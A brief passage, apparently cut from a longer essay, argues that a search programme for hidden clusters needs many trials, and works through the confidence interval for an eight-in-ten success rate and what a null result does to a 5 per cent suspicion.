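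Such a programme would also need many attempts. If searchers found eight of ten hidden clusters, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. With that range in Illustration 3, silence could lower a 5 per cent suspicion to anywhere from 3 per cent to nearly 0.1 per cent.
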